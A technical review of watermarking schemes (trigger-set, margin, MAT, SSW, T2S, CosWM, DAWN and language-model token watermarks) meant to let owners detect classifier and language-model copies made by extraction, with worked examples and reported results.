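*Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) describes an early method that marks the boundary without trying to widen any margins much. It uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier get them wrong. The owner produces candidates with the same kind of adjustment that EWE uses, moving every pixel a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the model's error. Some of the changed images cross the boundary, so the model misclassifies them, while others move closer to it but keep their correct answer. The owner takes equal numbers of both kinds as the secret key and continues training the model briefly until it classifies all of them correctly. The first kind pulls the boundary outwards at a few points, and the second holds it in place elsewhere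 so that ordinary accuracy suffers little.

The assigned answers here are the correct ones, which is unusual for a watermark. The evidence is that the suspect model gets hard images right when other models should not. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked model has an even chance on each key image, because the image lies so close to a boundary between two classes. The chance that such a model makes at most $e$ errors on $n$ key images is then

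$$2^{-n}\sum_{z=0}^{e}\binom{n}{z}$$

and the owner claims a match if this is below 5%. With 100 key images, the suspect must make fewer than 42 errors, which a coin-flipping model would manage about 4.4% of the time.

The even-chance assumption depends on the size of the change. Le Merrer and colleagues tested three small networks for handwritten digits and checked each key against separately trained unmarked networks. Some unmarked networks passed the ownership test when $\varepsilon$ was 0.025 or 0.1, but none did at 0.5. Most competent models still classify a slightly changed image correctly, so the owner needs changes large enough to fool other people's models as well.

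The mark survived some tampering with the source model's parameters. After the researchers set 75% of the weights to zero in a convolutional network, it lost fewer than 4 of its 100 key answers on average. A recurrent network lost about 60 after they removed half its weights, although it still classified 98.7% of digits correctly. But Le Merrer and colleagues assumed that the thief has an exact copy of the model, and they left model extraction to future work. The method seems poorly suited to surviving extraction, since it keeps the changes to the boundary small and local, and a thief who trains a new network on ordinary digits would learn little about them.

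### Training a wide margin around mislabelled images

Kim and colleagues designed their watermark for extraction. It uses 100 randomly mislabelled images, the kind of trigger that had vanished from the copy after plain training, but it changes the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta; D_b) + \frac{\lambda}{|D_q|}\sum_{(x,y')\in D_q}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y'\big)$$

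The first term is the usual loss on the ordinary data $D_b$. In the second, $D_q$ is the trigger set, $y'$ is the owner's wrong label for image $x$, $h_\theta$ is the source model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The inner maximization searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on the owner's label, and the outer minimization trains the model to give that label despite the change. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the trigger loss matters relative to the ordinary loss.

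Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Kim and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient ascent. It starts from $\delta = 0$ and repeats this step five times:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{Proj}_\epsilon\Big(\delta + \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y')\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\eta$ is 1/255 and the bound $\epsilon$ is 5/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each step changes every pixel by one brightness level, and the final image differs from the original by at most five levels at any pixel. The function $\text{Proj}_\epsilon$ trims any change that exceeds the bound, although five steps of one level cannot exceed it.

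A model with two inputs shows what the inner step adds. Suppose the score is $s = 3x_1 - x_2 + b$, a positive score means the owner's label, and the trigger has a score of 0.5. The model already gives the trigger the owner's label, with a loss of $\log(1+e^{-0.5}) = 0.47$. Now let each input move by up to 0.2. The worst move lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, which reduces the score by $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$, to $-0.3$. The label flips and the loss rises to 0.85. Plain training would minimize only the loss of 0.47 at the trigger itself. Margin training minimizes the loss of 0.85, which pushes the trigger's score above 0.8, where every point in the neighbourhood gets the owner's label.

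Margin training makes it harder for a deep network to memorise the trigger as an isolated exception. Suppose a trigger is a photograph of a truck with the label "bird". Kim and colleagues argue that margin training moves the truck's representation away from the decision boundary and in among those of real birds. The source model's output for the truck then resembles its output for birds. The thief queries many birds but never the truck, and a copy that learns to treat birds as the source model does tends to label the truck a bird too. They illustrated this with a two-class example on synthetic points, where the copy lost a plain trigger but kept one with a wide margin.

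This is close to what the soft nearest neighbour loss does in EWE, except that Kim and colleagues do not train for overlap directly. They also place few limits on the owner's choice of triggers. With ten classes, 100 images have $9^{100}$ possible sets of wrong labels, so a thief is very unlikely to guess the right one. The owner can pick the wrong labels at random, or give each image the wrong label to which an ordinary model assigns the highest or lowest probability. All three choices gave higher success rates in copies than EWE did in the same tests.

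### How many marked answers reached the copies

The thief in the main tests had the owner's training images and the same 34-layer residual network, but started from random parameters. The source model gave the owner's answer on all 100 triggers in every run. The copies gave it at these rates, averaged over three runs:

| How the thief trained the copy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 82.00% (±1.00) | 70.67% (±7.57) |
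| Hard labels | 51.33% (±4.93) | 40.00% (±8.89) |
| Soft labels and true labels | 72.67% (±6.66) | 62.66% (±10.12) |

An unmarked CIFAR-10 model matched none of the triggers, as expected, since every assigned label is wrong, so even the 40% match rate in the weakest case is strong evidence against a suspect model. The copies also performed well, and on CIFAR-10 they were more accurate than the source model, at 91% to 93% compared with 87.81%.

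Hard labels damaged the watermark more than true labels did, probably because soft labels show how close each image is to a boundary, and the thief who mixes in true labels still receives the soft ones. It is unclear how much weight this thief gave to the true labels, because Kim and colleagues give the weight on the source model's answers as 0.3 in their main text and 0.7 in their appendix. The difference matters because they also found that the watermark success rate drops as this weight falls.

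In two other tests, the thief had less knowledge and used soft labels. In the first, the thief queried the CIFAR-10 source model with photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The copy repeated 72.00% of the marked answers, although it was only 63.99% accurate on CIFAR-10. In the second, the thief had the original training images but trained a different network, the 11-layer VGG11. That copy reached 86.00% clean accuracy and repeated only 32.00% of the marked answers.

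The copy's architecture mattered more than the queries did. The copy never trains on the triggers, so its answers there depend on how it classifies inputs that lie between its training images. Two networks with the same architecture tend to classify these inputs similarly, while a network with a different architecture may agree with the source model on nearly every ordinary image and still draw the boundary differently between them. Kim and colleagues say only that a different architecture makes it harder for the copy to generalise to the trigger set, but their margin measurements fit this explanation.

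They estimated each trigger's margin by searching for the smallest change that flipped the answer. This gives an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the average margin was 0.0232 in the source model, or about 5.9 brightness levels. In the copies it was 0.0094 with soft labels, 0.0078 with hard labels and 0.0080 with true labels mixed in, or between 2.0 and 2.4 levels. These copies all had the same design as the source model, and they lost about 60% or more of the margin, which left little room for the boundary to shift further before the triggers' answers flipped.

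However, margin only roughly predicts survival. The hard-label copy and the copy with true labels had nearly the same margin, but their success rates were 51.33% and 72.67%.

The owner can train for a wider margin. Kim and colleagues varied the number of steps in the inner search from 1 to 8 and raised the bound with it. Wider margins gave higher success rates in the copies but lower clean accuracy in the source model. Even eight steps did not produce a perfect success rate, because it was hard to train the source model to give every trigger a wide margin. Raising $\lambda$ had similar effects and made the results more variable. Using more than 100 triggers also lowered clean accuracy.

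The best support for the explanation comes from an attack in which the thief also queries the source model on slightly altered images, choosing the alterations that most change its answers, and trains the copy to match those answers. The copy learns more about the decision boundary, and it repeated 98.33% of the marked answers, so a thief who copies the source model more precisely also copies more of the watermark.

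### Part of the signal travels through mistakes

Some of the watermark reaches the copy because the source model misclassifies some ordinary images. In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues trained a source model on CIFAR-10 with the margin scheme and found that it classified only 88.46% of its own training images correctly. A normal network of the same kind gets nearly all of them right. They attribute this to the widened region around each mislabelled image. The region around a truck labelled "bird", for example, also captures some ordinary trucks near it. A thief who queries those trucks receives the answer "bird" and trains the copy on it.

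To test this, they removed every training image that the source model got wrong from the thief's queries and repeated the extraction. The watermark success rate in the copy fell from 78.6% to 53.4%, so about a third of it depended on the source model's wrong answers to ordinary images. The thief also had fewer queries, but about 88% of them remained, so that probably doesn't explain such a large drop. The remaining 53.4% must have reached the copy another way, plausibly through the shift in representations that Kim and colleagues describe.

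The experiment also suggests that a thief with true labels for the queries could attack the watermark by discarding the images that the source model misclassifies. Buying those labels would, however, reduce the benefit of stealing the model. A watermark that relied less on these mistakes would be harder to filter out and would reduce the source model's accuracy less.

### Choosing images that already look like two classes

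One way to reduce the damage is to choose triggers that are already near the boundary. Li, Maharana and Guo (2024), in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*, choose images that show features of two classes, such as a horse with the colouring of a dog. If the owner labels that horse "dog", the model can learn the answer by relying more on colour. The thief's images of real dogs have the same colouring, so the copy can learn to rely on it too. Li and colleagues call the method MAT, from "multi-view data", meaning images with several features that a model could use to classify them.

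The argument uses a simple linear classifier and represents the odd horse as $w_0v_0 + w_1v_1$, where $v_0$ is the typical feature of dogs, $v_1$ is that of horses, and the two are at right angles. The dog score depends only on the $v_0$ part and the horse score only on the $v_1$ part, so the model can raise this image's dog score only by using the image's dog feature.

Suppose an odd horse has $w_0 = 0.4$ and $w_1 = 0.6$, and the classifier multiplies the dog feature by $a$ and the horse feature by $b$. With $a = b = 2$, the scores are 0.8 for dog and 1.2 for horse, so it answers "horse". Training on the owner's label might raise $a$ to 4, which makes the dog score 1.6 and changes the answer to "dog". A pure dog now has scores of 4 and 0, and a pure horse has scores of 0 and 2, so the API returns a 98.2% probability of dog for the first and an 88.1% probability of horse for the second. A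 copy that matches both probabilities must give the dog feature twice the weight of the horse feature, so it also calls the odd horse a dog, with a probability of 59.9%. A thief who received only hard labels would have no reason to weight the two features differently.

To find such images, the owner trains an ordinary model first and calculates a score for each training image $x$ with true label $y$:

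$$LM(x) = \max_{j\neq y} M^j(x) - M^y(x)$$

$M^j(x)$ is the model's raw score for class $j$, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The result is negative when the model is right, and close to zero when the runner-up class nearly won. The owner takes the 100 images with the highest values and relabels each one as its runner-up class. The source model then trains on the remaining images and the triggers, with one extra term:

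$$L(\theta; D_b) + L(\theta; D_q) + \frac{\alpha}{|D_q|}\sum_{(x,y')\in D_q}\big\|f(x)-m_{y'}\big\|$$

$D_b$ and $D_q$ are again the ordinary data and the trigger set, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra term. $f(x)$ is the representation of a trigger, and $m_{y'}$ is the average representation of the class that the owner assigned to it, calculated from the previous pass through the data. The extra term pulls each trigger towards that average. Kim and colleagues' scheme has the same aim but uses an inner search, which slows training considerably.

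Li and colleagues made the theft slightly more realistic by training the source model on half of the training data and giving the thief the other half. On CIFAR-10, the extra term raised the share of marked answers that copies repeated from 52% to 74% for soft-label copies and from 37% to 56% for hard-label copies. On CIFAR-100, it raised the soft-label rate from 62% to 77%. On ImageNet, with a large transformer network, the soft-label rate was 82% with or without it. Hard-label copies on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet repeated fewer than 10% of the marked answers when the owner used the full method, but these copies were only about 15% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 6% on ImageNet, so the thefts had also failed.

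Both the choice of image and the choice of label matter:

| Trigger images | Assigned label | CIFAR-10 copy | CIFAR-100 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest calls | Runner-up class | 74% | 77% |
| Random images | Runner-up class | 12% | 56% |
| Easiest images | Runner-up class | 1% | 9% |
| Closest calls | Random wrong class | 32% | 15% |
| Closest calls | Least likely class | 2% | 9% |

The number of ambiguous images is limited. On CIFAR-10, the copy gave the owner's answer on 75 of 100 triggers and on 88 of 200, so doubling the triggers added only 13 matches.

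A VGG11 copy repeated 62% of the marked answers on CIFAR-10, and a copy trained on house numbers repeated 67%. The drop for a different design is much smaller than Kim and colleagues reported, perhaps because any competent network learns the dog-like features that MAT relies on. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different networks and amounts of data. The margin scheme also transferred less well in Li and colleagues' tests than its inventors had found.

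MAT's weakness is that its marked answers are plausible mistakes. A benign model may confuse the same horse with a dog, so a match is weaker evidence than it would be with a random label. Li and colleagues compare the suspect with a benign model in a statistical test and report p-values of about $10^{-11}$ for the soft-label copy on CIFAR-10 and $10^{-4}$ for the hard-label copy. They do not give the benign model's match rate.

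### Training against a simulated thief

A wide margin and a well-chosen image are both indirect ways of making a watermark easy to copy. The owner can also extract a copy of the model in advance and check whether it keeps the watermark. DeepTracer uses such a copy to select the best triggers after training. Two other schemes use one during training to adapt the watermark to extraction.

*Deep Neural Network Watermarking against Model Extraction Attack* (Tan, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes SSW, a scheme that trains two helper models alongside the source model. The positive shadow model learns from the source model's answers, as a thief's copy would, while the negative shadow model learns from the ordinary training data, as an honest competitor's model would. The owner adjusts the pixels of the trigger images so that the source model and the positive shadow model give the assigned label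 and the negative shadow model gives a different one. SSW alternates between training the source model, updating the positive shadow model and adjusting the triggers, then selects the triggers that work best.

The negative shadow model is needed because adjusting an image until a copy gives the marked answer can make every model give that answer. The owner would then accuse innocent competitors.

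T2S, short for "Tuning to Survive", avoids this problem by leaving the triggers alone. Mei and colleagues, who published it in June 2026, adjust the source model instead. They start with a source model $\theta_T$ that carries an ordinary trigger-set watermark, and a practice copy $\theta_S$ that has learned the task without the watermark. Each round begins with one step of simulated theft, on a batch of ordinary training images:

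$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{KD}(\theta_T,\theta_S)}{\partial \theta_S}$$

$L_{KD}$ is the loss that a soft-label thief minimises, and here $\lambda$ is the practice copy's learning rate. The owner then measures the practice copy's error on the triggers, $L_{WM}$, and works out how a change in the source model would affect that error:

$$\frac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial \theta_T} = \frac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial \theta_S'}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta_S'}{\partial \theta_T}, \qquad \frac{\partial \theta_S'}{\partial \theta_T} = -\lambda\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{KD}}{\partial\theta_T\,\partial\theta_S}$$

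The second factor is a second-order derivative, because the update to the practice copy already contains a derivative. The source model's own update combines this signal with the ordinary classification loss $L_{Utility}$:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{WM}}{\partial\theta_T} + \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_{Utility}}{\partial\theta_T}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the source model's learning rate, and a larger $\alpha$ protects clean accuracy at the expense of the watermark.

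The calculation can be shown with models that each have one parameter. The source model answers $tx$ to an input $x$ and the practice copy answers $sx$, with $t = 1$ and $s = 0$. The thief queries $x = 1$ and minimises $\tfrac12(s-t)^2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the copy to $s' = 0.1$, and raising $t$ slightly would raise $s'$ by a tenth as much. Suppose the trigger is $x = 2$ and the owner wants the answer 3. The copy answers 0.2, and the squared loss $\tfrac12(2s'-3)^2$ has a slope of $2 \times (0.2-3) = -5.6$ with respect to $s'$. Multiplying by 0.1 gives a slope of $-0.56$ with respect to $t$. The owner therefore raises $t$, which moves the copy's answer to the trigger closer to 3 even though the thief never queries the trigger.

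By default, T2S marks 500 images of a source class with a learned pattern. For CIFAR-10 these are trucks, which the owner labels "frog". Mei and colleagues optimise the pattern so that an unmarked model classifies the images as trucks even more confidently. That probably explains why unmarked models almost never label them "frog".

The tests of SSW and T2S used the same thieves, who had the training images and the same network design. They covered two versions of SSW, one that fine-tunes an existing model and one that trains from scratch. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

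| Task | Scheme | Unmarked model | Soft-label copy | Hard-label copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SSW, fine-tuned | 3.00% | 65.25% | 21.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | SSW, from scratch | 0.60% | 89.60% | 72.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | T2S | 0.32% | 99.87% | 97.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | SSW, fine-tuned | 0.26% | 91.24% | 15.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | SSW, from scratch | 0.22% | 92.73% | 34.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | T2S | 0.12% | 95.42% | 68.68% |
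| Tiny-ImageNet | SSW, fine-tuned | 0.57% | 84.83% | 86.71% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SSW, from scratch | 0.22% | 89.28% | 88.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | T2S | 0.20% | 93.93% | 90.40% |

T2S performed best on every task, and its advantage was largest with hard labels on the two CIFAR datasets. The hard-label copy on CIFAR-10 was 82.01% accurate, so the watermark survived in a copy that was still usable. On Tiny-ImageNet, the hard-label copies had only about 36% test accuracy, compared with about 50% for the source models.

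The rehearsal accounts for most of this. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate of the same truck triggers in soft-label copies from 3.73% to 99.87%. It also raised the rate from 31.30% to 99.73% for blends of two classes and from 52.33% to 94.47% for images from outside the task. The choice of classes mattered less. Across all pairs of source and target class in CIFAR-10, the success rate in soft-label copies averaged 99.27%, with a low of 78% for cats that the owner labelled as dogs.

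The practice copy has the owner's training data and the same design as the source model, so the main tests closely match the theft that T2S simulates. Mei and colleagues also tested different data and designs. Queries from three other image collections gave success rates of at least 99.76% on CIFAR-10. A wider residual network kept 99.96% of the watermark, while two small transformer-based networks kept 80.53% and 85.20%. All three networks did much better than the 32% in Kim and colleagues' test of a design change.

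Mixing true labels into the copy's training remains a more effective attack. With a smaller copy, it cut the success rate of T2S to 73.87% on CIFAR-10 and left it at 80.67% on CIFAR-100. The success rate of SSW trained from scratch fell to 60.00% on CIFAR-10 and 45.40% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 results varied between runs by about 19 points for T2S and 32 for SSW.

The rehearsal also needs more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning. On one graphics card, one pass through CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network took 425 seconds and 4.9 GB of memory. Larger batches cut the time to 137 seconds but needed 17.6 GB. T2S needs only a few such passes, but it must start from trained models. When Mei and colleagues started both models from random parameters, the source model had only reached 36.47% accuracy after 30 passes. The memory needed for second-order derivatives is the main obstacle to using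 the method on much larger models.

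## Can the ownership signal be carried by the outputs a model returns?

Entangled and margin-based watermarks need the copy to generalise to triggers that the thief never queries. Output watermarks do not have this requirement, but they also alter the answers that honest customers receive.

How much of an ownership signal the outputs can carry depends on what the API returns. A list of ten probabilities can hold a faint pattern, but a single class label can only be right or wrong.

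### A hidden wave in the class probabilities

Charette and colleagues call their scheme CosWM. The owner's secret key has three parts: a target class $i^*$, a frequency $f_w$ and a direction $v$. The direction is a random list of numbers, one for each pixel, scaled to have length 1. Multiplying each pixel by its number and adding up the results gives $p(x)$, which places the image $x$ somewhere along a line. CosWM then adds a cosine wave along that line. For the target class the API returns

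$$\hat q_{i^*} = \frac{q_{i^*} + \varepsilon\big(1+\cos(f_w\,p(x))\big)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

and for every other class it returns

$$\hat q_i = \frac{q_i + \varepsilon\big(1-\cos(f_w\,p(x))\big)/(m-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

Here $q$ is the model's original probability, $m$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the wave. When the addition to the target class goes up, the additions to the other classes go down together. The additions always total $2\varepsilon$, so dividing by $1+2\varepsilon$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 again.

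Suppose a model with 10 classes gives the target class a probability of 0.90, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. When the cosine is 1, the API returns $(0.90+0.10)/1.10 = 0.909$. When the cosine is −1, it returns $0.90/1.10 = 0.818$. Other cosine values give results in between. A customer who sees 0.85 for one photograph and 0.89 for another has no reason to suspect a watermark, because the order of the images along the secret line looks random without $v$.

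Adding the wave only when the API answers could cost an unpredictable amount of accuracy. Charette and colleagues therefore put the altered probabilities into the training loss as well:

$$L = -\sum_{j} y_j \log \hat q_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The network learns to get the right class on top after the wave has been added. In their main tests they tuned the strength so that clean accuracy stayed within 1% of the unmarked models' average.

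### Finding the wave in a copy

The owner needs a sample of the inputs that the thief used for training, which can come from the API's logs. The owner sends them to the suspect model, records the target class's probability for each, and calculates $p(x)$ with the secret direction. The owner then discards the images with the lowest probabilities, usually the bottom quarter or half, because the wave is clearest where the probability is high.

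The remaining points are unevenly spaced along the line. CosWM looks for a wave in them with a Lomb–Scargle periodogram, a method that astronomers use on irregular measurements. For each frequency $f$ it calculates

$$P(f) = \tfrac12\left[\chi_0^2 - \chi_f^2\right]$$

where $\chi_0^2$ is the squared error of the best constant fit to the outputs and $\chi_f^2$ is the squared error of the best wave with frequency $f$. A high value means that a wave explains the outputs much better than a flat line does. The owner divides the average power in a narrow window around $f_w$ by the average power elsewhere, and this ratio is the strength of the watermark.

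Eight outputs from the example, four at 0.909 and four at 0.818, are each about 0.045 from their average, so $\chi_0^2$ is about 0.0165. A wave of the right frequency fits them exactly, so $\chi_f^2$ is zero and the power is about 0.0083. In a case study with $f_w = 30$, Charette and colleagues found a tall peak at the right frequency in a copy. The peak vanished when they repeated the calculation on the same copy with a different random direction.

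Frequencies between 30 and a million all gave a strong signal, and the method got worse when the frequency was very low or very high. An owner can therefore choose from many frequencies as well as many directions.

### Copies trained on several models at once

CosWM is designed mainly to survive ensemble distillation, in which the thief queries several models, averages their answers and trains one copy on the averages. This often gives the thief a better copy, and the averaging also weakens most watermarks. If one model of eight labels a truck "bird" as a watermark and the other seven label it "truck", the average strongly favours "truck".

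Averaging shrinks the wave but doesn't change its frequency. In the example, the marked model's answer swings by 0.091. If the seven unmarked models always give 0.90, the average swings between 0.890 and 0.901, an eighth as much. The power falls to a sixty-fourth because it depends on the square of the swing. The owner can make up for this by collecting more outputs. Charette and colleagues reliably detected the wave with 100 outputs when the thief had copied a single marked model, and with 1,000 when the thief had averaged eight models.

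The test was a ranking task on CIFAR-10, with half the training images used for the source models and half for the thief. Each of ten marked models had ten copies, each trained on the averaged outputs of that model and up to seven unmarked ones. These ten copies were mixed with 100 other models, most of them copies of the other nine marked models, and all 110 were ranked by watermark strength. A perfect ranking would put the ten copies of the marked model being tested first.

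With one or two models in the average, CosWM ranked the copies about as well as DAWN, the false-answer scheme of Szyller and colleagues. With four or eight, CosWM did much better than both DAWN and a fingerprinting method, which relies on mistakes that a model and its copies already share. Larger averages needed a larger $\varepsilon$, which lowered the source model's accuracy. CosWM still did better when every model in the average carried a watermark, because a wave along another owner's direction looks like noise. The experiment measured only ranking, so an owner with a single suspect model would also need a threshold for making an accusation.

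### What the theorem guarantees

Charette and colleagues support the design with a theorem about the power at the secret frequency. In the simplest case the thief copies one marked model, whose confident answers follow the wave almost exactly. The theorem then gives

$$P(f_w) \ge \tfrac12\left[\chi_0^2 - L_{se}\right]$$

Here $\chi_0^2$ measures how much the copy's outputs vary around their average, and $L_{se}$ is the total squared difference between the copy's outputs and the source model's. If the copy imitates the source model closely, $L_{se}$ is small, and the wave must account for nearly all of the variation in the copy's outputs. So a thief can't imitate the probabilities well without keeping the watermark.

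The general version, for an average of $N$ models, has a mistake in its proof. It applies the triangle inequality to sums of squared errors, but the inequality holds only for their square roots. Two errors of 1 can combine into an error of 2, whose square is 4, while the proof would allow at most 2. Adding the square roots first repairs the bound:

$$P(f_w) \ge \tfrac12\left[\chi_0^2 - \Big(\sqrt{L_{se}} + \tfrac{1}{N}\sqrt{\hat\chi^2} + \tfrac{N-1}{N}\sqrt{\tilde\chi^2}\Big)^2\right]$$

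where $\hat\chi^2$ is the error left after fitting a wave to the marked model's outputs, and $\tilde\chi^2$ is the same error for the average of the other models. This guarantee is weaker than the published one, but the two agree in the single-model case above. In both versions, the other models' errors count for more as $N$ grows, so the guarantee fades in large averages unless the owner makes the wave stronger.

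The theorem assumes that the copy matches the averaged probabilities and that the owner tests it on inputs from the thief's own training set. A thief can build an accurate model without meeting the first condition, for example by training partly on true labels. When Charette and colleagues tried an equal mix of true labels and the models' answers, their ranking stayed close to perfect with averages of one, two or four models. With eight, they had to give up more accuracy in the source model to get a high score. The theorem also does not limit how often an honest model would show a peak at $f_w$ by chance.

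### What is left when the API returns only the top class

Charette and colleagues trained their copies on full lists of probabilities. If the model returned only hard labels, most of the wave would be lost, because probabilities of 0.909 and 0.818 would both become the same class name.

The wave can still change a hard label when the target class nearly ties with another. Suppose the model gives the target class 0.46 and a rival 0.50. At the top of the wave, the target class rises to 0.509 and the rival drops to 0.455, so the API returns the target class. At the bottom, the target class has 0.418 and the rival 0.465, so the API returns the rival. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and ten classes, the wave can change the label only if the target class trails by less than 0.10 or leads by less than 0.011, and an accurate model has few such images.

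A copy trained on these hard labels might pick up a slight ripple in the boundary of the target class. The standard test would probably miss it, because it measures a smooth wave across confidently classified images, and the hard labels for those images are all identical. The owner could instead count labels on borderline images, but would need many more queries. The test also fails if the thief's service returns only hard labels, even when the copy learned the wave perfectly, because the periodogram is computed from probabilities.

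### False answers to a few queries

DAWN works with either kind of label because its signal is a wrong answer. It sits between the model and the client and requires no change to training. For each query, DAWN applies a cryptographic hash to the input and a secret key, producing 256 bits that look random. It reads the first 128 bits as a number and returns a false answer if that number is below $r_w \times 2^{128}$, where $r_w$ is the share of queries the owner wants to mark. The other 128 bits determine how it shuffles the highest class probabilities. If $r_w$ is 0.5%, a client who sends 50,000 queries receives about 250 triggers.

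The same input always gets the same answer, whoever sends it, so a thief can't expose the false answers by repeating a query or comparing two accounts. Because each client has a different trigger set, a match also identifies the account whose queries trained the copy. Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN against two extraction attacks and report that every copy carried the watermark, with an accuracy loss of 0.03% to 0.5%.

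The scheme assumes that the thief does not know the right answers. A thief with some true labels could filter out the false answers, as with the margin scheme.

DAWN can't protect a model whose weights leak. The false answers come from the software in front of the model, so the model itself has no watermark. If an employee or an intruder takes the file, the stolen model will give its normal answers to all 250 triggers, and the owner's test will find nothing. Any copies the thief makes from the file will also lack the watermark. A trigger set trained into the model does well in this situation, as Poursiami and colleagues showed in their tests of high-dimensional classifiers, so an owner who fears both leaks and extraction would need both kinds of watermark. CosWM probably has a similar weakness, because the wave enters in a final calculation that someone with the file could remove.

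### How a word preference reaches a copied language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its API usually returns only the finished text, so the owner has no list of probabilities to alter but can influence which tokens the model chooses.

The green-list watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a set of "green" tokens for the next position. It then adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the model's raw score for each green token. Suppose the model is choosing between two equally likely words, and only one is green. With $\delta = 2$, the green word becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the model picks it 88% of the time. The same preceding tokens always produce the same green set, so the green word appears more often after those tokens throughout the model's output. A copy trained on this output learns the preference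 without needing the key.

To test a text, the owner counts its green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. The detection score is the number of standard deviations above this expected count, so a text with 92 green tokens scores 6.9.

Other watermarks leave the model's probabilities alone and change only the source of randomness. In the Gumbel-max scheme, the key and the preceding tokens determine a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 for every candidate token $v$, and the model picks the token with the highest $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is its probability. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and numbers 0.5 and 0.9, their values are 0.315 and 0.768, so the model picks the second. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is still chosen with its original probability.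 With one fixed key, however, the same preceding tokens always lead to the same choice, and a copy of the model can learn that choice.

Researchers call marked text radioactive if training on it leaves a trace in the model. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) defines a dataset as $\alpha$-radioactive for a statistical test if the test can reject, with a p-value below $\alpha$, the hypothesis that a model never trained on that dataset.

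### Strong transfer from long texts

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent success. It modifies the Gumbel-max scheme by switching at random between two keys, so that the model doesn't always give the same reply to the same prompt. A source model with 14 billion parameters wrote worked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on only the correct solutions that could teach it something new, about 2,000 to 2,400 for each watermark.

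The test fed the training solutions back into the copy and recorded the token it gave the highest probability at each position. Each prediction scores $-\ln(1-R)$, so a prediction with $R = 0.9$ scores 2.3. The average score is 1 for an unmarked model and higher for a copy that tends to predict tokens with a high $R$. The test excluded repeated cases, because a copy could repeat a marked token from the preceding text without having learned the watermark. This left between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions for each watermark.

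The p-value for TextSeal was $3.7 \times 10^{-110}$ when the test gave more weight to positions where the model had a real choice of words, and $2.1 \times 10^{-84}$ without this weighting. The plain Gumbel-max watermark and SynthID, which Google uses in its Gemini models, also carried over to the copies trained on their text. When each copy trained on the same amount of text, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace per token, as expected, because it repeats its choices most consistently.

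The watermark survived in a copy that had also improved at mathematics. The copy trained on TextSeal's watermarked solutions solved 79.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 64.5% before training, while the copy trained on unmarked solutions reached 75.5%.

The test is hard for an owner to run, though, because it needs the texts the thief trained on and the copy's prediction at every position. An owner could have logged the texts, but reading the predictions requires the copy's weights or an unusually open API.

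Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, propose a test that also works on a closed model. They measure how likely the copy is to produce a green token after each of $n$ chosen passages. If the weights are available, the owner reads the probabilities directly. Otherwise the owner asks for one token after each passage and counts the green ones. Calling the average $g$ and the green share of the vocabulary $\gamma$, the p-value is at most

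$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

If half the vocabulary is green, an average green fraction of 0.55 over 1,000 passages gives a p-value bound of 0.0067. An average of 0.52 gives 0.45, and the owner would need about 10,000 passages to bring that down to 0.0003.

They also change which green tokens get a boost. The plain scheme raises every green token equally, including words that make no sense in context. Theirs uses a stand-in model, since the owner can't know what the thief will train, and adds a multiple of

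$$\Delta_t = q_t\big(\mathbb{I}[t\in S] - L\big), \qquad L = \sum_{t\in S} q_t$$

to the score of each token $t$. Here $q_t$ is the stand-in's probability for the token, $S$ is the green set, and $\mathbb{I}[t\in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise. The formula approximates how much training on token $t$ would raise the stand-in's overall preference for green tokens. For two green words with probabilities 0.50 and 0.01 and two others with 0.40 and 0.09, $L$ is 0.51. The likely green word gets 0.245, the unlikely one gets 0.005, and the others get −0.204 and −0.046. The boost goes almost entirely to a word that the model might well have written anyway.

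On the school mathematics problems, at the same source-model accuracy, the plain green list gave a p-value of 0.09 and the new scheme gave 0.01. This is an improvement, but 0.01 is still weak evidence for accusing a company of theft. The gap between this and TextSeal's result is partly due to the different tests, since a conservative bound over chosen passages will give a larger p-value than a test using a million predictions on the thief's own training data.

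### No transfer from a model that grades answers

The main recent negative result is from *JudgeStealer* (August 2026), where a green-list watermark did not carry over to two copies of the source model. The detection score fell from 6.9 in the source model to −0.22 and −0.26 in the copies. The source model was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, used as a judge, which is a language model that grades other models' answers. The copies had 1.7 billion and about 1 billion parameters.

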